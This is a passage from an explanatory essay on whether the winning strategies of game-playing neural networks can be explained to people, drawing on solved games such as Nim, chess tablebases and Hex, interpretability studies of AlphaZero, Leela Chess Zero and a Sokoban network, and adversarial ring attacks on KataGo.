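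These worst-case results rule out a method that works quickly on every possible network, including networks built to be confusing. Trained networks may be easier, and Nanda's addition network evidently was. Researchers can also set a weaker requirement. Adolfi and colleagues describe a kind of circuit that a computer can find quickly, which performs the task and includes at least one necessary part but may include many unnecessary ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the algorithms people use typically find circuits that are only approximately the best.

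An explanation can be hard to find but easy to understand, which matters for the dispute about winning strategies. The conjecture that people could understand whatever a network relies on is about whether such explanations exist, not how anyone finds them. If researchers were given a small circuit for KataGo's shoulder hit, they could run it on a few thousand positions, swap its activity and see within a day whether it worked. They might never prove that no smaller circuit would do, but a Go player who wanted to know why the network favours the move would hardly need that proof.

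## What solved games show about winning without rules

In some games simpler than Go, mathematicians or computers have worked out the result of every position with best play, so people can check a proposed principle of good play against the truth. They can't do this in Go, because nobody knows the best move in most positions. People can therefore use solved games to test whether a strategy that always wins must have a short explanation.

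### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heaps have 3, 4 and 5 counters, a player can find the winning move by writing those numbers in binary and checking whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s.

| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
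| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has a 1 under each odd column, so the binary sum is 010, which is 2. The rule is to leave every column even. Only the 2s column is odd, and its only 1 comes from the heap of 3, so the winning move is to reduce that heap to 1, which changes 011 to 001. If the opponent then takes the whole heap of 5, the player reduces the heap of 4 to 1. Two heaps of one counter remain, so the opponent has to take one and the player takes the other.

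A short proof shows that the rule always wins. When every column is even, any move changes at least one digit of one heap and so makes a column odd. When some column is odd, some move makes them all even. To find it, the player takes the leftmost odd column, chooses a heap with a 1 in it, and switches that heap's digit in every odd column. The first digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who has once left every column even can therefore do so on every later turn. The empty board has only even columns, so the opponent can never empty it.

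Three heaps of up to 5 counters have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 positions, and a table could list the result of each. The player to move loses in 28 of them. Ignoring the order of the heaps, those are the empty board, any two equal heaps with the third empty, 1-2-3 and 1-4-5. Someone who studied only the table might notice this and play perfectly by always leaving one of these positions. They still wouldn't know why 1-4-5 is on the list, or that 2-4-6 joins it when heaps can be larger. Their summary would be like the domino network that tested only four divisors, which gave the right answer for every number used to select it. The same rule would work for ten heaps of up to 1,000 counters, where a table would need about 10^30 entries.

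The theory of Nim extends to every impartial game, where both players have the same moves available from any position. Under the Sprague–Grundy theorem, described in *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), each position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap if the player who makes the last move wins. The size of that heap is the position's value, which is the smallest whole number that isn't the value of any position the player can move to. For example, if the available moves lead to positions with values 0, 1 and 3, the current position has value 2. The player to move loses if the position has value 0.

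This theory is very short, but using it can take a lot of work. In Nim, a heap's value is simply the number of objects in it. In some other impartial games, a player may have to check most of the possible continuations to find the values, and for a few, such as Node Kayles, computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists.

### A short rule that training missed

Zhou and Riis also trained programs in the style of AlphaZero to play Nim. The smallest version started with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, which gives 3,840 positions. The largest had seven heaps and 645,120 positions, still tiny compared with chess. The value network correctly identified the winning player about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about half the time with seven, which is no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the policy network's top-ranked move was hardly more likely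 to be correct than a random one.

According to Zhou and Riis, the failure occurs because seeing only part of a Nim position gives no information about who is winning. Suppose there are three heaps of 0 to 7 counters each, and one is hidden, with every size equally likely. Whatever the two visible heaps are, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the hidden heap makes the position lost for the player to move, so seeing them doesn't help predict who is winning. In Go, by contrast, someone who sees only three quarters of the board can still make a useful guess about who is ahead, and a network can start from such partial clues and improve.

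This can't be the whole explanation. In addition modulo 113, one of the numbers alone also gives no information about the answer, yet the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned it. But that network trained on correct answers. A program that learns Nim from self-play begins with almost random games, which the player in the losing position often wins, and Zhou and Riis cite evidence that a modest share of wrong labels can keep a network from learning to tell odd from even. Zhou and Riis also used small networks, with at most 100 passes of search per move. Other researchers have set networks' weights by hand to tell odd from even perfectly, so a network can hold the rule even if this kind of training doesn't find it.

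Nim therefore shows that a program trained like AlphaZero can miss a winning strategy that fits in one line. If Go had such a strategy, KataGo's weights might not contain it. The experiment also somewhat supports the view that Go strategy consists of many small reasons, because AlphaZero's method worked in chess and Go, where partial clues are plentiful, and failed in Nim, which lacks them. However, even plentiful clues could follow a pattern that people could state briefly.

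### Tables built backwards from checkmate

Chess endings are harder than Nim, but computers have solved all those with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A computer builds an endgame tablebase backwards, one set of pieces at a time. For an ending that only White can win, it does the following:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
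2. Mark the positions in which Black is already checkmated.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move to one of those. White mates in one.
4. Mark every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a position from step 3. Black can't avoid being mated on the next move.
5. Continue in the same way, one move further from mate each time, until no new positions turn up. Everything left unmarked is a draw.

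If a capture is possible, the computer looks up the result in a table with fewer pieces. The procedure fits on a page, and it finds perfect play without using any chess knowledge beyond the rules.

King and rook against king has roughly 37,000 arrangements after removing rotations and reflections, and White can always mate within 16 moves unless Black can capture the rook at once. Beginners learn a short method instead of a table of the best move in every position. White uses the rook to keep the black king on one part of the board and brings up the white king. When the kings face each other with one row between them and it is White's turn, a rook check along the black king's row drives it back a row. If the kings are not lined up this way, White makes a waiting move with the rook. When the black king is at the edge of the board, the same check is mate.

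A player who uses this method will often choose a different move from the table's and will often take longer to win. The method is a true and sufficient explanation of how to win the ending, but it doesn't explain why the table ranks one winning rook move above another. An explanation of a winning strategy may therefore be short even if an explanation of a particular perfect player is long.

Checkmating a lone king with a bishop and knight is harder to learn and can take 33 moves. The most difficult part is driving the king out of a corner where mate can't be forced, but the French player Philidor published a method for doing this in 1777.

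### Wins that people had missed

In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive arrangement that they believed would let a king and knight draw against a king and two bishops. The tablebase showed that the bishops generally win. The side with the bishops can need up to 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate, and up to 78 to give mate. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so in ordinary play the defender can claim a draw in many of these lost positions. In 1988 the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others, but went back to fifty in 1992.

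The longest forced mate in chess with six pieces on the board takes 262 moves, in an ending with rook and knight against two knights. The first capture takes 243 moves to reach. With seven pieces, the longest mate takes 549 moves. Computers haven't finished the eight-piece tables, but a limited search in 2021 found a position that takes 584 moves to reach a winning capture, a promotion or mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and thought that a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner.

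These wins are strong evidence that winning play can exist without any explanation that people know of. They are weaker evidence that no explanation exists, partly because the records are the most extreme cases among trillions of positions. A table's moves can also look stranger than winning requires, because some tables minimise the number of moves to mate and others the number of moves to the next capture. Both kinds are perfect, but in one position with a queen against a rook, the first mates in two, while the second takes the rook and mates a move later. Some of what looks mysterious in a 549-move win may come from saving a move here and there, which a person who only wants to win doesn't need to do. Still, nobody has found a slower method that a person could follow in that ending.

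People can sometimes make correct general statements about an ending even when the win is very long. In 1934 Alexei Troitzky made two such statements about the ending with two knights against a pawn on the edge of the board, where a win can take over a hundred moves. In 1989 researchers checked both statements against a tablebase and found them correct in every detail.

The tables must also have a great deal of regularity, because computers can compress them. One set that records only results covers every ending with three to five pieces, about 26 billion positions, in 157 megabytes, or about one bit for every twenty positions. But no person can learn chess from a compressed file, and 157 megabytes is nearly four times the size of a network with ten million weights. Results alone also aren't enough to win, because a player who only knows which positions are won could move from one to another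 forever without getting closer to mate.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, studied chess endings to find out whether people could understand the knowledge stored in such programs. *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) treats intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, in addition to making information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes the program that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had a computer work out the best move in all four million positions and store the results.

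Thompson's table needs a lot of memory and almost no calculation. A short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation needs very little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. Michie objected that a person gets nothing from an entry in the table, because it gives a move without showing how the move helps to mate the opponent. A search through millions of continuations is no easier to follow. The programs that people can understand lie between these two extremes, in what he called the human window.

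Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe two ways to make a winning strategy understandable to people. One is to start from the table and look for features shared by positions with the same best move, so that one rule can replace many entries. The other is to start from the search and have an expert divide the ending into stages. With queen against rook, White might first drive the king to the edge and then separate it from the rook. The program then searches only as far as the next goal. If a player has ten moves to choose from each turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering 10^20 lines, but four stages of five turns need only 4 × 10^5. Each stage also gives a person a reason for the moves in it.

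Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs of this kind should also be the cheapest to run, since memory and calculation both cost money, and a complete table needs far too much memory while a complete search needs far too much calculation. If that were generally true, engineers who only wanted to save money would produce programs that people can understand. But a program can avoid both extremes without being intelligible. AlphaZero stores far less than a table of all chess positions and searches far fewer continuations than a complete search, but it relies on its network to do this, and the network is the part that people can't read.

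Michie also tested whether experts could learn what was in the tables. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied two bishops against a knight, an ending that the best analysts had misjudged. They later tested his play and found that he had mastered part of the ending but could not master all of it, so he still fell short of a table that a computer had built without any understanding.

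Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted an ending entirely beyond human understanding, so they chose two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They took one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had apparently awed the grandmasters. That may be true, but grandmasters have other reasons to ignore a difficult, time-consuming request, and the missing replies don't show that anyone tried and failed.

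In earlier work, people supplied a program with the features of a position that might matter, and the program worked out rules from examples. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted programs that would also invent the features and then teach them to experts. They reported very good progress with two such programs, DUCE and CIGOL, but the teaching remained a long-term aim. If a program can sort positions correctly using concepts it has invented, then the table has a shorter description. Whether that description is inside the human window depends on whether a person can learn those concepts.

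Some players found the window without such programs. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on tablebases for more than twenty endings, looking for methods and typical positions that players could use. He finished the series confident that people would keep finding explanations of this kind. His books are closest to the middle position, because they explain many parts of perfect play without claiming to replace the tables.

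### A proof without a strategy

In the game of Hex, people know who should win without knowing how. The board is a diamond of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones, one trying to connect the top edge to the bottom and the other the left edge to the right. A full board always contains exactly one of these connections, so there are no draws. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win.

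The proof is by contradiction. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it by putting a stone anywhere, then ignoring that stone and playing as if they were the second player. If the strategy required the cell where that stone already is, they would put a stone in any other empty cell instead. An extra stone never does harm in Hex, so the first player would win. But both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy. Hex is finite and has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy, and it has to be the first player.

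The argument is short, anyone can follow it, and it works for every size of board. Yet it doesn't give the first player any useful move after the opponent's reply. Zhou and Riis call a result like this an ultra-weak solution, because it settles only who wins from the start. So a proof may explain very well why someone can win without explaining how to play. A similar argument applies to Go. If White could always win, Black could pass on the first move and steal White's strategy, so Black should at least draw. But the argument no longer works in actual games, because they give White extra points to make up for moving second.

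### Boards of any size

Another mathematical result suggests that chess and Go have no rule like Nim's. In the early 1980s, researchers proved that when the board can be any size, deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete for chess with suitably many extra pieces and for Go under one common version of the rules.

A problem is EXPTIME-complete if a computer can solve it in exponential time and every other problem of that kind can be translated into it. No method can therefore solve every chess or Go position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's width. A time limit that grew as the fourth power, for example, would be 16 times as long for a board twice as wide, but the time needed would still eventually exceed it. Unlike the results about finding the smallest circuit in a network, this one doesn't depend on the unproven belief that P and NP are different.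 In Nim, by contrast, the work of finding the binary sum grows only in proportion to the number of heaps.

So chess and Go have no rule that is fast, perfect and valid for every size of board. But KataGo usually plays on a 19-by-19 board, which has a fixed number of positions. The theorem allows a simple rule for that one size, however unlikely this seems. It also allows a short description that works on every board, as long as it is slow to use, like the procedure for building tablebases.

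The essay *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes an imaginary, enormous computer that applies such a procedure to all of chess. Its program would be tiny, and almost anybody could understand how it works, but no opponent could understand its play without somehow taking in the entire tree of possible games. A reader commenting on the essay points out that the length of the shortest possible description of a table depends on how the table chooses between equally good moves. The short program completely describes a table that takes the first such move in alphabetical order, but a full description of one that chooses at random has to include every random choice. Those choices would make up most of the description without helping anyone understand why the table wins.

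The theorem also covers perfect play in every position, including ones that would never come up in a real game. A winning strategy can need much less. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who always gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. They give the example of Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A player who memorises only the first move, which is to take the whole heap of 2, will always win, because every move after that takes one counter and the opponent has no real choices. An expert also has to know what to do with the heap of 2 when some of the other heaps have gone, which depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

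A program can beat every human player without playing perfectly. Zhou and Riis found that Leela Chess Zero searched more than a million positions without finding a forced mate in five moves, starting from a position in a game between Leela and Stockfish. An older kind of chess program would typically find the mate almost at once. An explanation of how Leela beats people might therefore be much shorter than an explanation of perfect chess, but it would also have to account for Leela's mistakes.

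### Listing the lines

When a move wins by force, someone can always explain why by listing every reply, the winning answer to each reply, and so on until the game ends. For a mate in two with five possible replies, the list has five short lines, and a chess player will accept it as the full explanation.

The same answer soon becomes too long. If Black has three legal moves each turn, a mate in 16 involves 3^15 lines, or about 14 million. Many of them pass through the same positions, so a table of a few tens of thousands of entries is enough for king and rook against king. The beginner's method gives a shorter answer for that ending. A rook check wins because it drives the king back a row. For the 549-move mate, people have the complete answer in a table but no shorter one. For move 37 they have neither, because nobody has worked out the lines that would show whether it wins.

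## What has been found inside networks that play chess, Go and Sokoban

Researchers can use solved games to check whether a principle of good play is true, but to find out whether a trained network relies on it, they have to examine the network's internal activity. They have done this for AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

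AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so a concept that its network shares with chess players probably comes from the game itself. An image classifier, by contrast, may have a concept of a dog only because people labelled its training pictures. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for these shared concepts. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "the player has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and mobility gives a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from the hand-picked features in the 2016 version of Stockfish and wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of the pawn structure.

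The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and the activity after each layer consists of 16,384 numbers. For every concept and layer, the researchers trained a probe of this form:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the layer's activity for a given position. The w's and b belong to the probe, and a penalty during its training pushes most of the w's to zero, so that it relies on a small part of the activity. (For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also turns the sum into a probability.) The researchers kept the probe simple to stop it from working out the concept by itself. They tested each probe on positions from human games that it had not trained on, and scored it by

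r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. For Stockfish's total score, which combines all its features, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained network. The probe's typical error was therefore less than half of what it would be if it always guessed the average.

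Early in training, the same probe did very badly. It began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Probes for many other concepts followed a similar pattern, and a second training run produced similar results. So AlphaZero's training runs have more in common than Wolfram's did, at least in when and where these human concepts appear.

The probes got better from layer to layer at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must work out some of the opponent's possible moves and their consequences without tree search. Information about threats in general and about the balance of material was easiest to read in the early layers. The later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

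The probes failed for some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Many of the failures involved pawns. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe restricted to a small part of the network's activity could miss information about them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In twelve of them the probe's estimate was far too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. These errors pointed to a real difference between the programs. Stockfish's scoring rule can ignore such captures because its search always plays exchanges out, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to take the capture into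 account.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have found something that usually occurs alongside it. A probe for pins, for instance, might respond whenever a queen and king stand on the same line. Researchers could test this by changing the concept and seeing whether the network's move changes, but McGrath and colleagues explain that it is difficult to change one concept alone in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, which changes several other concepts too. Researchers could instead alter the network's activity directly, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

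The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's concepts overlap with human ones. But people chose every concept the probes tested for, so the study was very unlikely to reveal a new one, such as those grandmasters have since learned from AlphaZero.

### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have stronger evidence about how Leela Chess Zero uses information about where pieces will go later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its network relies only on rules of thumb about the current position or also represents future moves. They switched off tree search and studied the part of the network that suggests moves. Even without search, it had a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, a popular chess site.

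The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

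Their main method, called patching, is a kind of interchange intervention. They altered each puzzle position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, because the altered detail then probably matters for a reason that simple rules of thumb miss. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position.

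In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, it was the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example), and in the late layers, the square where the first move lands (g6). On average, overwriting the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the right move's chances by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect in each puzzle was equivalent, on average, to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

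The second line of evidence concerns how information gets from h4 to g6. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a number for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which sets how much one square receives from the other. In one head in layer 12, the number that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square was often very large. Jenner and colleagues set that number to zero and left the network's other 1.5 million or so attention numbers alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was at least as damaging as a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero did much less harm.

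The researchers also found heads that connect squares according to how a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 about what a rook there would attack. Blocking such information in the heads for the relevant piece greatly reduced the chances of the right move in 60% of the puzzles they tried, while blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

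A probe trained to find the third move's square from the network's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The patching and attention experiments show that the network often also uses this information.

These results come from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so they may be partly specific to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not establish whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela does consider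 several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead (probably counting each player's moves separately, as Jenner does), but that this varies widely between positions.

So a strong game network contains more than rules of thumb about the current position. People can explain the knight move by saying that it leads to mate on h4, and this reason refers to real parts of the network. But neither study gives the full procedure by which Leela looks ahead, and look-ahead is only part of good chess. If KataGo's developer is right that move 37 has little to do with deep calculation, a similar mechanism in a Go network would not explain that move.

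### Forgotten puzzles

Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network with the logit lens, which feeds the activity from an earlier layer directly into the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move the network would score highest if it stopped at that layer.

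Their most detailed example is a puzzle that Leela solves. Black checks with a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes the knight, and a rook on h6 then mates along the open file. The table shows the probability of four first moves at different points in the network (layer 0 is the first layer).

| First move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
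| Knight to g3 (correct) | 7% | 0% | 27% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen takes on e5 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Queen to g1, check | 9% | 1% | 23% | 49% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Rook to h6 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 9% | 52% | 10% | 0% |

After the first layer, the network's move would be to capture material on e5. The knight move is slightly ahead by layer 6, but by layer 9 it has fallen behind a queen check that just loses the queen. At layer 12 the rook move leads. This is the mating move, but it is too early to play it because the h-pawn is still in the way. The knight move is firmly ahead only in the last two layers.

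In other puzzles, the network ranks the right move first in an earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they counted only those where the network played the rest of the winning line correctly once it was given the first move. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar conditions. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

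To check whether the middle layers had found the right move by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the network's final probability for the right move was only 5.8%. Setting the single attention number from Jenner's experiment to zero reduced it to 1.0%, so even this small probability depended largely on look-ahead.

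The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it plays.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They used Stockfish's features to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect things such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers leaned towards attack, while the late layers leaned increasingly towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then shifted the activity after layer 13 in a direction that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

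The direction of the change matters, since random changes of the same size had much less effect. But the change does more than stop the late layers from dropping a solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the change solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The study's percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 were puzzles that no layer had solved before. A good part of the gain therefore seems to come from making the network favor bolder moves, which tend to work in puzzles.

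Bold play is usually a mistake in ordinary games. When Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. The layers that drop some winning sacrifices are also the ones that improve Leela's play the most. Training would not have rewarded these mistakes, because the training search gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the preference for safety carried over to them from positions where it works. In actual play, Leela's tree search finds many of the lost moves again, given enough time.

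Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network does not guarantee that its output will follow the algorithm. Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would wrongly predict that it plays the mate in two. A better account is that Leela also marks down risky moves, and that this tendency sometimes overrides what it finds by looking ahead. People can understand both parts, but they can't yet say exactly how the network marks down risky moves, or predict from this account alone which sacrifices it will reject. Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one.

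### How a Sokoban network plans

The most complete account of planning in a trained player comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network that researchers have studied learned from rewards alone. It has no built-in model of how moves change the board and no tree search, so any planning must have developed in training.

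The Sokoban network's behaviour already suggested that it plans. Giving it extra time before its first move raises its solve rate by 4.7%. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), its plan improves with more computation, and it has learned to pace about, which gives it more time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, then used probes to find the plans and showed that changing them changes what the network does. They thought the plans developed in a way that resembled a search working forwards and backwards at the same time.

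*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced this search in the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later go right. For a box that has to go two squares down and then two squares right, the plan appears as two high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

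The network builds such a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks the squares next to each box and each target with possible directions.
2. It extends these marks a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, it puts negative numbers in the channels. The same weights that extend a path carry the negative numbers back along it, which removes the dead end and lets another path take over.
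4. If two paths leave a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

To test the account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the network had stored from earlier steps in the 59 channels that they thought held the plan, and its solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. When they changed the channels for box movements to make the network choose a different action, it did so 86.3% of the time. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which the routes weaken each other, and both routes stayed active.

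The researchers also used their account to help the network solve a larger board. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on a much larger board its paths were too unstable to reach the end. According to the account, increasing the path-extending weights should help. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. This successful prediction is strong evidence that they understand this part of the network.

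The Sokoban network generally chooses the route that connects box and target first, rather than comparing the lengths of the routes. Someone watching it play might think it compares lengths, because it tends to take short routes and was trained with a small penalty for every step. Short routes usually connect sooner, but the researchers used their knowledge of how it chooses to make it take the longer of two routes.

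Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and the drop of 10.5% shows that the channels outside the plan matter too. However, they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

This is about the best evidence there is that a trained player can have an explanation people can grasp. A person can read the four steps above and see how the network gets a box to its target. The description is also specific enough for somebody to try Filan's second test by writing a new program that plays the same way. But Sokoban suits this kind of research because a plan is a route on a grid, the squares where it has to end are marked, and computer scientists already knew about searching from both ends. Go has no marked squares to aim for, and nobody has a list of the principles that a network might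 be using to play it.

### Beating KataGo with a ring

No comparable account exists of how KataGo wins, but people have learned a good deal about one way it loses. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program found a strategy that would look foolish against a person.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human player would see the danger and connect the ring to safe stones or capture the group in the middle. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring and usually the game.

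Before KataGo had any defence against it, the attack won more than 97% of its games against the program at superhuman settings. The attacker could still beat KataGo when the program made up to ten million passes of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version when KataGo made 4,096 passes of search per move. The developers added more positions, and the researchers trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo made 65,536 passes per move.

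The defence clearly helped, but it doesn't seem to have taught KataGo the general rule that an opponent can capture a ring like any other group. If it had, the ring's size and shape should hardly matter. One possible reason for the weakness is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This rule of thumb would work for nearly all groups in normal games, but it could fail when the stones form a loop and the same information comes round again.

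KataGo accurately judged which groups were safe in the positions that good players reach, but not when groups formed rings. Before the attack, someone explaining its strength might well have said that it judged the safety of groups accurately, without mentioning this exception. Thousands of games against strong opponents would have supported that explanation, and nobody could tell from KataGo's wins that it was incomplete.

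Filan's first test would have exposed the gap, because anyone who could predict KataGo's play against an unfamiliar strategy would have known that it would lose its rings. An account that missed this may still correctly explain how KataGo beats people who play normally, but it doesn't cover everything the network does, and it would be a poor basis for trusting KataGo in kinds of positions nobody had checked.

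Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. Those who think the weights are the shortest account can point out that a brief description of KataGo's skill missed the sort of exception they had warned about. The other side can reply that the attack is also a strategy a network learned by training, and that it defeats a superhuman player. It can be explained in a few sentences, and a person learned it well enough to win with it. But the attack works only because KataGo has this particular flaw. It therefore shows that some strategies found by training are easy to explain, but not that KataGo's own strategy is.

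## What human players have learned from superhuman programs

A person who learns the ring attack learns how KataGo loses. To support the view that people can understand the winning strategy, we need examples of a person learning something that makes a superhuman program strong. Each example would show that at least one machine concept isn't alien to humans. The endgame scholar John Roycroft tried to learn an ending from a tablebase and mastered only part of it. But a tablebase contains only moves and results, while a trained network also has internal activity where researchers can look for a concept to teach.

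### A concept before it has a name

McGrath and colleagues could test AlphaZero only for chess concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had named, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Their method starts from AlphaZero's search. After searching a position, the program has a line of play that it prefers and others that it has rejected. Call the network's activity at some point along the preferred line z⁺, and its activity at the same point along a rejected line z⁻. The method looks for a list of numbers v that satisfies

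v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every such point. The dot stands for a weighted sum like the one in McGrath's probes. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which were (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along the rejected one. The list v = (1, 0) would work, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. It ignores the second number, which doesn't distinguish the two lines. The method also favours lists in which most entries are zero, so that v depends on a small part of the activity.

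The vector v captures how the good line differs from the bad one inside the network, and nobody has to say in advance what it stands for. Researchers can then use it to score any other position. Positions that score especially high serve as examples of the concept, and AlphaZero's moves in them serve as the solutions.

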